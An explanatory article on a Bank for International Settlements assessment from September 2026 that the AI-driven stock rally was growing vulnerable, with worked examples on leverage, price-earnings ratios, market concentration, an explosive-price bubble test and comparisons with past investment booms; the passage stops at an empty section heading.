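# The BIS assessment of September 2026 that the AI stock rally was increasingly vulnerable

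## What the BIS said about the AI stock rally in September 2026

In mid-September 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, reported that the artificial intelligence (AI) boom behind two years of steep gains in world share prices was showing growing signs of vulnerability. The BIS said investors had become more cautious about whether future spending on AI would pay off, particularly because the large American technology companies were relying more on debt. Press coverage of the assessment does not report that the BIS predicted a fall in share prices.

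A share is a part of the ownership of a company, and its price is the one at which it last traded. A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. An index such as the S&P 500, which follows about 500 large American companies, combines many share prices into one number, and most well-known indices weight each company by its market value. If a company makes up 7% of such an index, a 10% fall in its shares lowers the index by 0.7%, even when no other share price changes. A few very large companies can therefore raise an index, which is why people can speak of an "AI rally" in world stock markets although most listed companies neither make chips nor train AI models.

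A rally is a sustained rise in prices. A correction is a marked fall after such a rise. Market commentators usually reserve the word for a drop of at least 10% from the latest peak, and call a drop of 20% or more a bear market. Both thresholds are conventions with no theory behind them. The word "correction" also implies that the earlier prices were wrong, but a 10% fall doesn't prove that. A correction can leave much of a rally's gains intact. For example, if an index climbs from 100 to 150 and then drops by 10%, it stands at 135, and anyone who bought at 100 is still up 35%.

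### The BIS and its Quarterly Review

The BIS dates from 1930, and 63 central banks own it. It takes deposits from central banks, gives their governors a place to meet, and employs economists who study the financial system. In the notes to its podcast, the BIS (2025) describes itself as "a hub for central banks and other financial regulatory and supervisory authorities". It cannot regulate markets, set a country's interest rate, tell a bank how much to lend or stop a technology company from issuing bonds. Even the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which meets at the BIS and writes the international standards on bank capital, depends on national authorities to turn those standards into binding rules. The BIS has influence because central bankers and supervisors, who do hold such powers, read its market commentary, as do fund managers and financial journalists looking for clues to what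 worries central bankers.

The September assessment is very probably the market overview in the *BIS Quarterly Review*, the BIS periodical on international banking and financial markets. The account here comes from a three-sentence news item by Gelonghui (格隆汇), a Chinese financial news service, titled *BIS警告AI概念行情现脆弱迹象，债务激增引发新担忧* (2026) (roughly, "BIS warns that the AI rally shows signs of fragility; surge in debt raises new worries"). Gelonghui mentions only the BIS's "latest report" and gives no title, authors or review period, so the identification is based on the report's timing and subject.

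The timing and subject both fit the BIS's *Quarterly Review*. Gelonghui's item appeared on the Sina Finance website shortly before 9 a.m. Chinese time on Tuesday 15 September, when it was not yet 3 a.m. in Basel, which points to publication on Monday 14 September. The *Quarterly Review* comes out on Mondays. The BIS released the September 2025, March 2026 and June 2026 issues on the 15th, 16th and 15th of those months, all Mondays, and BusinessWorld also gave Monday as the release day of the December issue in *BIS raises concerns of gold and stocks double bubble* (2025). According to the BIS's description of the series, the March, September and December issues review market developments over the past quarter. The June issue leaves markets out because the *Annual Economic Report*, the BIS's yearly survey of the world economy, appears at about the same time. The June 2026 issue accordingly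 contained just two articles, one on central banks' lending operations and one on the risk that a party to a currency trade fails to deliver its side (BIS, 2026).

If the identification is right, the September overview was the first since March, and the quarter under review ran from about June to early September. The two-year rally would then be background, and the growing caution and rising debt would be the summer's new developments.

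The March issue gives an idea of how the BIS produces its *Quarterly Review*. The Monetary and Economic Department prepares it, and the BIS (2026) listed six people on that month's editorial committee: Gaston Gelos, Benoît Mojon, Daniel Rees, Andreas Schrimpf, Frank Smets and Hyun Song Shin. The overview, *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (2026), described the quarter market by market. On the day of release the BIS (2026) also published a recording of about half an hour in which Shin summarised the issue and answered journalists' questions with Gelos and Smets, as the three had done in September 2025. Press reports on a *Quarterly Review* can therefore mix printed sentences with spoken answers. Gelonghui attributes its one quotation to the report and mentions no briefing.

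The BIS attaches a notice to the *Quarterly Review* that the views in it do not necessarily reflect those of its member central banks. Membership in the BIS therefore does not mean that the US Federal Reserve or the European Central Bank (ECB) endorsed the September assessment. The notice on the BIS's shorter bulletins also separates the authors' views from those of the BIS itself, so "the BIS said" is a fair way to report a market overview but is less accurate for a bulletin.

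### The argument and its indicators

According to Gelonghui, the BIS's main finding was that the AI boom, which had pushed world stock markets up sharply over two years, was showing more and more signs of *cuiruo* (脆弱), which can mean "fragile" or "vulnerable". This was because investors were becoming "increasingly cautious" about the profitability of future AI investment, particularly as the leverage of large American technology companies kept climbing. The world economy was also full of uncertainty, with geopolitical tension, more volatile energy prices and public finances under pressure. Gelonghui wrote in Chinese, so its quotation has been translated twice and may not match the BIS's own words in English.

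| Indicator attributed to the BIS | Value | Comparison period | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| World share prices, driven by the AI boom | No figure | Past two years | Up sharply |
| Investors' caution about the profitability of future AI investment | No figure | Not stated | Rising |
| Leverage of large US technology companies | No figure | Not stated | Rising |
| Geopolitical tension and energy price volatility | No figure | Not stated | Rising |
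| Pressure on public finances | No figure | Not stated | Not stated |

The table contains no numbers, which makes it thin evidence and limits what anyone can conclude from the press account. The reasoning can still be examined. In *AI and the global economy*, a bulletin of 28 July 2026, BIS economists described "a large, increasingly debt-financed investment surge" that was lifting trade and share prices. When a technology company orders chips and servers for a new data centre, its suppliers' revenue and profits rise, and investors pay more for their shares. Investors also pay for profits that they expect AI to bring later, both to the companies that build it and to those that use it. The economists were guarded about this later payoff, calling the productivity gains potentially large but uncertain and uneven across sectors and countries.

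The two parts are connected. Chipmakers have already earned their profits, but those profits come from customers who are betting on the later payoff and will not keep buying equipment for data centres that lose money. Doubt about the profitability of future AI investment is therefore also doubt about whether chipmakers can sustain their current sales, so the "increasing caution" in Gelonghui's account has a bearing on sales as well as mood.

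It is unclear from the news item how the BIS measured that caution. Economists usually infer it from prices, such as when a company's shares fall after it announces more spending, or when lenders demand a higher interest rate on its bonds. In its March overview, for example, the BIS noted that worries about AI spending and disruption had weighed on highly priced technology shares "despite solid earnings". When prices drop while profits hold up, something other than current profits has changed investors' minds. Inferring caution about AI from this is reasonable but loose, because a rise in interest rates can also push share prices down, even if investors' views of AI haven't changed.

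Leverage, the other sign, is the extent to which a company relies on borrowed money. Companies publish their debts, but there are several ways to measure leverage, and in a boom they can move in opposite directions. Suppose a company's debt grows from $100 billion to $150 billion while its yearly profit grows from $50 billion to $60 billion and its market value doubles from $1 trillion to $2 trillion. Its debt has risen from 2 times to 2.5 times its profit, but fallen from 10% to 7.5% of its market value. The second measure depends on the share price, so if the market value fell back to $1 trillion, the ratio would double to 15% without any new borrowing. Gelonghui does not report which measure the BIS used, and its headline, which refers to a "surge" in debt, is stronger than its text, which says only that leverage keeps climbing.

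The remarks on energy and public finances are relevant to the AI rally, although Gelonghui reports no link between them. *Progress and peril*, the opening chapter of the BIS's June annual report (BIS, 2026), described a world economy that held up surprisingly well until late February 2026, when conflict in the Middle East set off a crisis in the supply of energy and other raw materials. Expensive energy raises inflation, which keeps interest rates high. High rates cost most to those who need to borrow, and these now include technology companies that used to pay for their expansion out of profits. Governments with strained budgets also have less room to support the economy if a fall in share prices starts to hurt spending and jobs.

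Gelonghui's three-sentence account gives no date for a fall in prices and no estimate of its size. It contains neither the word "bubble" nor any statement that AI shares cost more than they are worth. The BIS may well have discussed valuations, meaning share prices in relation to profits, in passages that Gelonghui left out, but this news item is not enough to show that it did.

### Vulnerability and forecast

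A small calculation shows the difference between a vulnerability and a forecast. Suppose two companies each build data centres for $100 billion. The first uses its own money. The second puts in $40 billion and borrows $60 billion at 5% interest, which costs it $3 billion a year.

If the data centres earn $8 billion a year after running costs, the first company makes 8% on its money. The second keeps $5 billion after interest, or 12.5% on its $40 billion, so borrowing has served it well. If the data centres earn only $2 billion, the first company makes a disappointing 2%. The second cannot cover its interest out of the project and loses $1 billion, or 2.5% of what it put in. The general rule is

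$$r_E = r_A + \frac{D}{E}\,(r_A - r_D)$$

where $r_E$ is the return on the owners' money, $r_A$ the return on the whole project, $r_D$ the interest rate, $D$ the debt and $E$ the owners' stake. Debt multiplies the gap between what the project earns and what the loan costs, in whichever direction that gap runs.

The second company's larger loss in the bad case is a vulnerability, a condition that makes a bad outcome more damaging. A finding of vulnerability concerns the size of that loss, while a forecast would concern how likely the data centres are to earn $2 billion rather than $8 billion. The BIS could therefore be right that the rally had become more vulnerable even if a fall was no more likely in September than in June.

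Official warnings usually describe what a market fall could do without predicting that one will happen. On 31 August the Financial Stability Board (2026), which coordinates financial regulation among the large economies, released a letter in which its chair, Andrew Bailey, addressed the finance ministers and central bank heads of the G20 countries. Bailey was concerned that growing leverage, high valuations, market concentration and optimism about AI were interacting in a way that "could amplify a future market correction". The BIS had similarly warned in June that a major fall in share prices "could have larger macroeconomic consequences today than in the past" (The Next Web, 2026).

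The distinction is less clear in practice than in the algebra. Debt can raise $p$ as well as $L$, because a company that cannot meet its interest payments cuts its orders, and its suppliers' shares then fall. Investors' caution is more directly tied to $p$, since lenders who doubt the payoff charge more for new loans or decline to renew old ones. Moderate caution can be healthy because it slows the weakest projects before they grow. Rising leverage and investor caution are more worrying together than either is alone, because leverage rises when companies need more outside money, and caution makes that money harder to get.

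The BIS's warning is hard to disprove, because a vulnerable rally could still continue for another two years. For the same reason, a later fall in share prices would not prove that the BIS was right. Parts of the claim can be checked, though not in a way that tells investors when to sell. Company accounts will show whether leverage did rise over the summer of 2026, and the next sharp fall in share prices, whatever its cause, will show whether heavily indebted companies lose more than the rest.

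### Other warnings from the same weeks

On 10 September, four days before the assessment, the BIS's general manager, Pablo Hernández de Cos, gave a separate speech on AI at a conference hosted by India's central bank. The Star, in *AI boom poses new financial stability risks, BIS head says* (2026), reported from the speech that debt and private credit (loans from investment funds and other non-bank lenders) were increasingly paying for the boom. The same article contains a BIS estimate that the five largest technology firms would invest more than $1 trillion in AI over 2025 and 2026. The assessment also dealt with debt, but Gelonghui's account of it does not mention private credit or give any dollar amounts.

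The BIS assessment could also be confused with warnings from the ECB. The ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, said on Monday 14 September that AI valuations were "very high" and that a correction was entirely possible, according to the Chinese financial site Jinrongjie (金融界), in *欧洲央行副行长拉响“泡沫警报”* (2026). The next day its vice-president, Boris Vujčić, said in a podcast that share prices had not been so high relative to profits for a very long time, if ever. Both were talking about the level of prices, whereas the BIS, as Gelonghui reported it, was talking about debt and confidence. Chip shares also fell steeply in New York on 14 September, but Jinrongjie linked the selling of technology shares to calls from the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI for slower development, and did not mention the BIS.

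## Share prices, profits and concentration

Gelonghui's account of the September assessment contains no valuation figures. Market data from the same weeks show that American shares were valued at about their usual level of the previous ten years on the measure fund managers quote most, but were close to the most expensive on record on another measure, which averages profits over a decade.

Both measures are versions of the price-earnings ratio (P/E), which is the price of a share divided by the company's yearly profit, or earnings, per share. A $100 share in a company that earns $5 per share has a P/E of 20. Investors pay a higher P/E when they expect profits to grow or when bonds offer low returns.

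### Valuation ratios

The forward P/E uses the profits that analysts expect:

$$\text{forward P/E} = \frac{P}{F}$$

where $P$ is the price and $F$ the expected profit per share over the next twelve months. On 4 September 2026, ten days before the assessment, the ratio for the S&P 500 was 19.5, according to Butters (2026), in *Earnings Insight*, the weekly bulletin of the data company FactSet. The average was 19.8 over the previous five years and 19.0 over ten. Shares had looked much dearer a year before. FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2025) put the ratio at 22.5 in mid-September 2025, and by 29 October, as Butters reported, it had reached 23.1. That was close to the 23.4 that FactSet recorded for 1 September 2000, late in the dotcom boom in internet shares.

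The trailing P/E, which uses the profits of the past twelve months, was 26.5 on 4 September, above its ten-year average of 23.5. The forward ratio was 19.5, so expected profits were about 36% higher than those of the past twelve months (26.5 / 19.5 = 1.36). American shares were therefore priced at ordinary levels only if one accepted that profit forecast.

The cyclically adjusted P/E, or CAPE, avoids forecasts altogether. Its denominator is the average of ten years of real profits, meaning profits adjusted for inflation, so that a single boom or recession does not distort it:

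$$\text{CAPE} = \frac{P}{\tfrac{1}{10}\,(e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_{10})}$$

where $e_k$ is the profit per share of $k$ years ago in today's money. Jinrongjie, using figures compiled by the information service NextFin, put the CAPE of the S&P 500 in the low 40s in mid-September, against a long-run mean of 17 and a record of 44.2. It had been above 40 since May. The only earlier run of several months above 40 came just before the market peak of March 2000.

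Fast growth raises the CAPE because older, much smaller profits pull down the average. A market trading at 20 times its latest yearly profit has a CAPE of about 22 if real profits have grown by 2% a year, and about 30 if they have grown by 10% a year. The profit boom therefore explains some of the gap between 17 and the low 40s, and the dispute is over whether the boom will last.

The equity risk premium compares shares with bonds. It is the extra return that investors expect for holding shares instead of safe government debt. Nobody can observe an expected return directly, so analysts often use the earnings yield, which is the forward P/E turned upside down:

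$$\text{equity risk premium} \approx \frac{F}{P} - y$$

where $y$ is the yield on long-term government bonds. A forward P/E of 19.5 corresponds to an earnings yield of 5.1%. On 14 September the yield on ten-year US government bonds went above 5% during the day's trading, for the first time since October 2023, as Jinrongjie reported. The premium was therefore close to 0.1 percentage points. With trailing profits the earnings yield is only 3.8% and the premium is negative. This shortcut probably understates the true premium, since profits tend to rise with inflation and the interest on an ordinary bond does not. Even so, an investor who can get 5% from the US government has less reason to sit through a bad year in shares.

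None of these figures comes from the BIS, which published its own valuation evidence in the December 2025 *Quarterly Review*. The market overview in that issue, *Volatility challenges risk-taking* (2025), found that the P/E ratios of the "Magnificent 7" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) were approaching the top 10% of the historical range but were still well below the dotcom peak. The ratios of other technology companies, which had shorter records of profit, had come close to that peak. Chinese technology shares were generally cheaper, and those of other countries lay in between. In June 2026, the BIS's *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* named "stretched asset valuations and investor complacency" as possible sources of fragility in the main bond markets.

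### What a return to the average would mean

A high ratio of price to expected profits can return to its average if the price falls or expected profits rise. In October 2025 the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, traded at 28 times expected profits, against a ten-year average of 23, according to Insurance Journal (2025). To return to that average with expected profits unchanged, the price would have to fall by about 18% (1 − 23/28). If the price stayed the same, expected profits would have to grow by about 22% (28/23 − 1). If expected profits grew by 10%, a price fall of just under 10% would be enough.

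The result for September 2026 depends on which ratio and which average are used. The ten-year average of the forward P/E rose from 18.1 in November 2024 to 19.0 in September 2026 because recent years with high ratios replaced earlier years with lower ones. The average for the 25 years to November 2024 was lower, at 16.4 (Butters 2024, *Highest Forward 12-Month P/E Ratio For the S&P 500*).

| Ratio | Value | Average | Price fall needed, profits unchanged | Profit growth needed, price unchanged |
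|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 forward P/E, October 2025 | 28 | 23 (10 years) | 18% | 22% |
| S&P 500 forward P/E, 4 September 2026 | 19.5 | 19.0 (10 years) | 3% | 3% |
| S&P 500 forward P/E, 4 September 2026 | 19.5 | 16.4 (25 years to November 2024) | 16% | 19% |
| S&P 500 trailing P/E, 4 September 2026 | 26.5 | 23.5 (10 years) | 11% | 13% |
| S&P 500 CAPE, at the 40 it had exceeded since May | 40 | 17 (long run) | 58% | 135% |

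For the CAPE, the last column refers to growth in the ten-year average of profits, which takes years even in a boom.

The first forward-P/E row for September is reassuring only if the profit forecasts are right. If analysts cut their forecasts to the level of profits in the trailing ratio, and investors still paid 19.5 times forecast profits, the index would fall by about 26%. Analysts do tend to start too high. Over the past twenty years, according to Butters, they lowered their profit forecasts for a quarter by an average of 4.2% during that quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, however, they had raised them by 1.3%.

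### Concentration in a few companies

The Magnificent 7 made up about 20% of the S&P 500 by value in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the BIS, their share had risen to nearly 35% by December 2025, and they made up close to a quarter of global stock benchmarks. Other technology companies rose from 10% to about 15% of the S&P 500 over the same period, so the two groups together made up about half the index.

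An index fund buys the shares in an index in proportion to their market value. Someone who puts $10,000 into an S&P 500 fund puts about $3,500 into seven companies, most of which are spending heavily on AI or selling the equipment for it. The fund's manager makes no judgement about AI. When Nvidia's shares rise faster than the rest, Nvidia becomes a larger part of the fund without the manager buying any more shares, and new savers' money is invested in the new proportions. When the seven companies make up 35% of the index, a 20% fall in their shares lowers it by 7%, compared with 4% at their weight in November 2022.

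Euro area households own about €440 billion of shares in the seven largest American companies, and pension funds and insurers there hold a similar amount, partly through index products, according to Jinrongjie's summary of an August 2026 ECB staff analysis.

Concentration alone doesn't show that shares are overpriced, because large companies may earn large profits. According to NextFin figures for early 2026, which Jinrongjie also cited, the ten largest companies made up 38% of the value of the S&P 500 and 31% of its profits, so profits matched most of their weight. But investors were paying over a third more for a dollar of profit at the top ten than at the other companies. As the top ten's share of the index grows, their higher price-to-earnings multiples raise the multiple of the whole index further. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025) uses this combination of growing weight and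 high multiples to explain why some valuation measures for US indices had come close to their dotcom peak.

By the summer of 2026 chip makers outside the Magnificent 7 were driving the AI rally, so those seven companies accounted for only part of a world index fund's exposure to it. In the second quarter the shares of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, rose by 242% and produced 8% of the return of MSCI World, an index of shares in developed countries. The investment manager Walter Scott noted in *Chips, clouds, and China* that seven of the ten largest contributors to that return were chip-related, while Nvidia lagged well behind its peers.

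Demand for chips also explains why Asian markets joined the rally. AI servers need large amounts of memory, and South Korea's Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix are among the main producers. Taiwan's market depends heavily on TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's processors. Japan makes chips and chip equipment, though the BIS said the Japanese rally of late 2025 was driven mainly by politics and hopes of government spending. In June 2026, BNP Paribas' *Equity Perspectives* (2026) reported record highs in the American, South Korean and Japanese indices and attributed them to optimism about AI.

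Korea's main index, the Kospi, was more than 10% below its record by 11 June, as foreigners sold and local investors unwound bets made with borrowed money (Zhang, 2026, *How the AI trade is stirring dotcom-era jitters across global markets*). In July it was down by more than 25%. UBS's *Understanding semis volatility* reports that on one Thursday that month SK Hynix lost 11.5%, Samsung 8.8% and the Kospi 6.4%. American investors saw milder falls that summer, since the two chip makers make up a much larger share of the Kospi than any two companies do of the S&P 500.

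### The case that profits justify the prices

The chief investment office of the Swiss bank UBS remained positive about AI stocks through these falls. In June, after an index of US-listed chip shares had lost nearly 8% in a week, UBS's *Monitoring AI risks amid volatility* still recommended the suppliers of the AI build-out because "demand visibility, pricing power, and earnings momentum remain strong". UBS sells investments and benefits when clients stay invested, but company accounts support much of its argument.

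The best evidence that more than enthusiasm drove the rally is that the forward P/E fell, because expected profits grew faster than share prices. On 7 November 2024 the S&P 500 stood at 5,973 and analysts expected profits of $269 per share, a ratio of 22.2. By 4 September 2026 the index had risen 30%, to 7,748, while expected profits had risen about 47%, to roughly $397, which lowered the ratio to about 19.5.

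Reported profits were strong too. In the second quarter of 2026 the companies in the S&P 500 kept 17.0% of their revenue as profit, the highest share since FactSet's records began in 2009. BNP Paribas attributed the further rise in US shares over the summer to that quarter's results. Analysts expected third-quarter profits to be 28.5% higher than a year earlier, and had raised their forecast of 2026 profits from $305 per share in late October 2025 to $361 at the end of August. Butters found that the sectors with the highest forward P/E ratios were consumer discretionary (23.8), which includes Amazon and Tesla, and industrials (23.5), not information technology.

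In December 2025, BIS economists acknowledged that the rise of the Magnificent 7 rested on solid profit growth as well as hope, unlike the dotcom boom, when profits never caught up with expectations. The same text also warned about valuations.

The difficulty is that much of the profit growth comes from chip makers. Analysts expected the information technology companies in the S&P 500 to earn $255 billion in the third quarter, 62.6% more than a year earlier. Without the chip makers, the increase would have been 23.4%. Butters's figures imply that the chip makers' quarterly profit would rise from about $61 billion to $136 billion, an increase equal to about 43% of the profit growth of the entire index. Profits in the rest of the index would still grow by about 18%, partly because oil companies' profits were doubling due to the price of oil.

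Much of the chip makers' profit comes from other companies in the same index, and accounting rules make those companies' AI spending look more profitable at first than it may turn out to be. If a cloud company buys $100 billion of chips that cost the supplier $40 billion to make, the supplier records a $60 billion profit at once. The buyer spreads its cost over the chips' working life, so if they last five years, it deducts $20 billion a year. Their combined profit therefore rises by $40 billion in the first year, even if the buyer earns nothing from the chips. If the cloud company buys the same amount every year, the boost shrinks to $20 billion in the second year and zero in the third, then becomes a loss. Only rising purchases, or income from people who use AI, can keep combined profits growing.

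So a forward P/E of 19.5 assumes that the spending will happen, even though investors were starting to doubt that it would pay off. Two months later, the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) made a similar point. It described valuations as dependent on "very ambitious earnings expectations" and added that circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that buys its products, made the underlying demand hard to gauge. Shortages are a further reason for caution. In May, UBS's *AI exposure remains key amid strong growth outlook* welcomed bottlenecks and price increases that had spread from memory chips to processors, packaging and other parts. High prices raise profits during a shortage, but they also fund new factories, which eventually end the shortage.

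The direct damage from a slump in chips would be limited. If chip makers' expected profits halved and nothing else changed, S&P 500 profits would fall by about 9%. The greater risk is that investors would then also doubt the forecasts for cloud companies and pay a lower multiple of profits for both. The reply to UBS therefore doesn't refute UBS's argument. Profits had justified much of the rise in prices up to September 2026. Whether they would continue to do so depended on income from AI users. UBS itself observed in May that more capital spending alone was no longer enough to lift AI shares.

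### Valuation and timing

Valuation ratios are poor guides to when prices will fall. In November 2024 the forward P/E was 22.2, the highest in more than three years. An investor who sold for that reason missed a 30% gain, before dividends, by September 2026. A high ratio can even appear near the start of a recovery. The forward P/E was 13.1 on 23 March 2020, at the bottom of the pandemic crash. By 7 May, when analysts expected the energy companies to make a loss for the year, FactSet put it at 20.4.

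Shares can also fall when profits are good. By July 2026 American-listed chip shares had dropped about 19% from their June peak, even as analysts raised their profit forecasts, according to Deutsche Bank's *Semiconductor stocks reset but AI demand holds*. Investors had changed their minds about how long the demand would last, which no ratio based on the next twelve months could have shown.

The ratios are more useful for judging how much room there is for disappointment, though the effect on share prices also depends on how quickly the ratios fall. If the CAPE went from 40 back to 17 within two years, share prices would fall by about 35% a year, before counting any growth in average profits. Over ten years, the drop would be about 8% a year, and steady profit growth could offset most of it. According to Jinrongjie, ECB staff said in an August analysis that a correction was possible but its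 timing could not be known in advance, and that if AI proved truly transformative, share prices could end up much higher even after a fall.

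## Statistical bubble tests and past investment booms

Before September 2026, the BIS had already used more than valuation ratios to assess whether the AI boom resembled a bubble, in which prices rise well beyond what an asset's future income can justify. In December 2025, three of its economists tested whether share prices were accelerating as they had before earlier crashes. In June 2026, the BIS compared spending on AI with spending during the canal, railway and internet booms.

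Gelonghui's account doesn't indicate that the September assessment repeated or updated either exercise. The Hong Kong news site METROHK used "bubble" in its headline, *BIS警告AI股市泡沫風險升溫* (2026; roughly, "BIS warns of rising risk of an AI stock bubble"), but its opening paragraph doesn't mention the exercises. It adds only that the remark about investors' caution came from the BIS's head of economic analysis. Both items are too short to show that the BIS had dropped either method.

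### The test for explosive prices

The test appeared in *Bubble conditions in US equities and gold?*, a box in the *Quarterly Review* that the BIS (2025) released on 8 December. The box, by Giulio Cornelli, Marco Lombardi and Andreas Schrimpf, gives their own views and not necessarily those of the BIS. Economists have no agreed way to recognise a bubble while it lasts, because nobody can directly observe what an asset should be worth. The test avoids this problem by examining only the path of the price, not profits or interest rates.

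In normal times share prices move roughly like a random walk, in which the next change does not depend on how high the price already is. In a bubble it does, because gains attract new buyers, whose purchases push the price up faster. To tell the two apart, economists fit this equation to the data:

$$\Delta p_t = a + b\,p_{t-1} + c_1\,\Delta p_{t-1} + \dots + c_k\,\Delta p_{t-k} + e_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the price in period $t$, $\Delta p_t$ is its change from the previous period, and $e_t$ is the part the equation leaves unexplained. The constant $a$ allows for a steady drift and the $c$ terms for short-lived momentum. The key coefficient is $b$. If it is zero, the price follows a random walk, and if it is negative, high prices tend to fall back. If it is positive, high prices tend to be followed by larger increases. With $b = 0.02$ in monthly data, any departure from the price's previous path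 grows by 2% a month and doubles in about three years.

A positive estimate of $b$ could be due to chance, so economists calculate a test statistic by dividing the estimate by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate could vary by chance.

The test result depends heavily on the period chosen. For example, the eleven prices 100, 106, 99, 105, 98, 100, 103, 105, 111, 116 and 126 fluctuate at first and then rise sharply. The table shows the results of regressing each change on the previous price, without the momentum terms, for windows that all end at 126.

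| Window starts at | Price changes in window | Estimate of $b$ | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st price (100) | 10 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 2nd price (106) | 9 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 3rd price (99) | 8 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| 4th price (105) | 7 | 0.42 | 1.3 |
| 5th price (98) | 6 | 0.40 | 3.8 |
| 6th price (100) | 5 | 0.42 | 2.9 |

The early bouncing hides the take-off when the test covers all ten changes, but a window that starts at the low of 98 isolates it. Cornelli and colleagues used the Backward Supremum Augmented Dickey-Fuller (BSADF) test, a version that searches for such windows. The test holds the end of the window fixed, moves the start back through the data and keeps the largest statistic, which here is 3.8. Repeating the search for each later end date gives a curve that shows when the price was explosive.

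Keeping the largest of many statistics makes false alarms more likely. If 20 independent windows each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 64%. Real windows overlap, which lowers that chance, but no simple formula gives the reduction, so economists find the threshold by simulation. They generate thousands of random walks, which contain no bubble, run the same search on each and record the largest statistic. The 95% critical value is the value that only 5% of these largest statistics exceed. If it were 2.5 for the eleven prices above, the prices would count as explosive, because their statistic is 3.8.

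Cornelli and colleagues applied the test to the S&P 500 and the price of gold over about 50 years, ending in November 2025. By the end of that period, both had risen above the 95% critical value. Each had exceeded it before, but at different times. They cite gold before its fall in 1980, after the high inflation of the 1970s, and American shares before the dotcom crash. The last few quarters of the data were the only time in at least 50 years when both exceeded it together. The box does not give the start and end dates of the earlier episodes or the frequency of the price data.

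The 50 years refer to prices, not to the BIS's record of warnings. Nation Thailand's *BIS Issues First Alert in 50 Years Over Global 'Double Bubble' Risk* (2025) confused the two. The BIS had regularly warned about share prices, as BusinessWorld pointed out.

### Explosive prices without a bubble

A share price can accelerate as it would in a bubble even when it matches the share's value. Suppose a share pays a dividend of $1 a year, investors want a return of 7%, and they expect the dividend to grow at a constant rate $g$ for ever. Under a standard formula, the share is worth $1/(0.07 - g)$ dollars, which is $20 if $g$ is 2%. If good news about AI then raises $g$ by half a percentage point each year, the value rises to $22.2, $25, $28.6 and $33.3. A price that always matches this value would rise by $2.2 in the first year and $4.8 in the fourth.

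For this reason, economists often run the test on the ratio of price to dividends or profits. Cornelli and colleagues ran it on prices alone. Leaving out expected profits matters a good deal here because they rose faster than the S&P 500 between November 2024 and September 2026. The December result is therefore compatible with both a bubble and a run of good news about profits.

The test can also give a false alarm if it uses raw prices. A price that grows by a steady 7% a year goes from 100 to 107 to 114.5, so each change is 0.07 times the previous price and $b$ is 0.07. A savings account earning a fixed rate of interest would count as explosive for the same reason. Economists usually avoid the problem by taking logarithms, which turn steady percentage growth into equal steps, but the box does not mention whether the test used them.

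Gold pays no dividend, so profits cannot explain its rise. In 2025 it was heading for a gain of about 60%, its largest since 1979, and Hyun Song Shin of the BIS said it had become "much more like a speculative asset", according to BusinessWorld. Cornelli and colleagues reported that since the start of 2025, exchange-traded gold funds had consistently cost more than the gold they held, a sign of strong buying pressure. Individuals were putting money into funds for gold and American shares, while institutions were withdrawing from American shares and keeping their gold holdings flat. These patterns are better evidence of speculation than price movements alone. But people also buy gold because they worry about inflation and public debt, and the BIS acknowledged in the same issue that both motives could be contributing.

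The overlap between explosive prices for shares and gold is less striking than it sounds. Governments held the gold price at or near an official level until the early 1970s, so 50 years is almost as long as gold has traded freely. If each price were explosive a tenth of the time, independently of the other, both would be explosive in 1% of months, or six months in 50 years. One short overlap is therefore about what chance would produce. The two rises could also have a common cause. Investors in late 2025 expected the US Federal Reserve to cut interest rates, and lower rates tend to raise the value of both shares and gold.

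### Timing and later returns

Cornelli and colleagues wrote that the test "provides no information on when bubbles may burst", and that investors who join a bubble while it is growing can still profit. The signal can also disappear without a fall in prices. If the next price in the toy series were 129, a new record, the largest statistic would drop from 3.8 to 0.9 because the increase had slowed from 10 to 3. A series this short exaggerates the effect, but it also occurs in long ones. The BIS reported in March that investors were already moving out of large American companies' shares in late 2025, and a new test in September 2026 could have given a weaker bubble signal even if shares were still overpriced.

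The box also has a chart comparing explosive readings with returns over the following five years. High readings mostly preceded low or negative returns. This is in tension with the opening of the box, where Cornelli and colleagues wrote that there is no reliable evidence that price falls after strong rises are predictable.

The chart is weaker evidence than one would expect from its number of points. With monthly data, the five-year returns from January and February 1999 share 59 of their 60 months, so dozens of points can come from one episode. The chart also cannot include readings after November 2020, because five years of later returns were not yet available. That leaves a handful of episodes, and the two that the box names are famous because they ended in crashes.

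### Canals, railways and the dotcom boom

In June, *Progress and peril* (BIS, 2026) compared investment in AI with four earlier booms: canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and dotcom companies in the late 1990s. The BIS argued that each boom began with a genuine breakthrough, which then "attracted capital in excess of what commercial returns could ultimately justify". Each ended with a fall in investment and a recession.

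The BIS measured each boom by dividing investment by its level at the low point before the boom. An industry that invested $50 billion at its low and $150 billion four years later would have a multiple of 3. A chart plots these multiples for the four past booms and for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4 over ten years, but the chapter doesn't state the figure for any single boom. It also has no measure of share prices in the four past booms, and it describes their aftermath in one sentence covering all four, without the depth or length of any recession. The comparison can therefore show whether AI investment has grown at a similar pace, but not whether AI shares are as expensive as railway shares were or how bad a bust would be.

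The lack of share prices matters because prices and construction can peak at different times. British railway shares peaked in 1845, but construction spending kept rising until 1847 because Parliament had authorised thousands of miles of line and shareholders still owed instalments on shares they had bought with a small deposit. Anyone who judged the boom by investment would have thought it healthy two years after share prices began to fall. AI investment could also keep rising after share prices peak, since companies were locking in future capacity through long contracts, according to the BIS.

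Multiples also depend heavily on the starting point. If the industry in the example had invested $75 billion at its low, the same boom would have a multiple of 2. A multiple also does not show how much an industry matters to the economy. Investment that doubles from 2% to 4% of national income has a lower multiple than investment that quadruples from 0.25% to 1%, but it adds more than twice as much spending, and the economy loses more if the boom ends.

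The BIS wrote that the reversals in investment induced the recessions. That is a strong claim, because other things went wrong at the same time. Bank failures and a shrinking money supply did much to turn the slump after 1929 into the Great Depression, and tighter credit from the Bank of England and falling cotton prices contributed to the American crisis of 1837. The American recession of 2001, after the dotcom boom, was mild, and the four outcomes differ too much for their average to be useful.

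### Four busts as evidence

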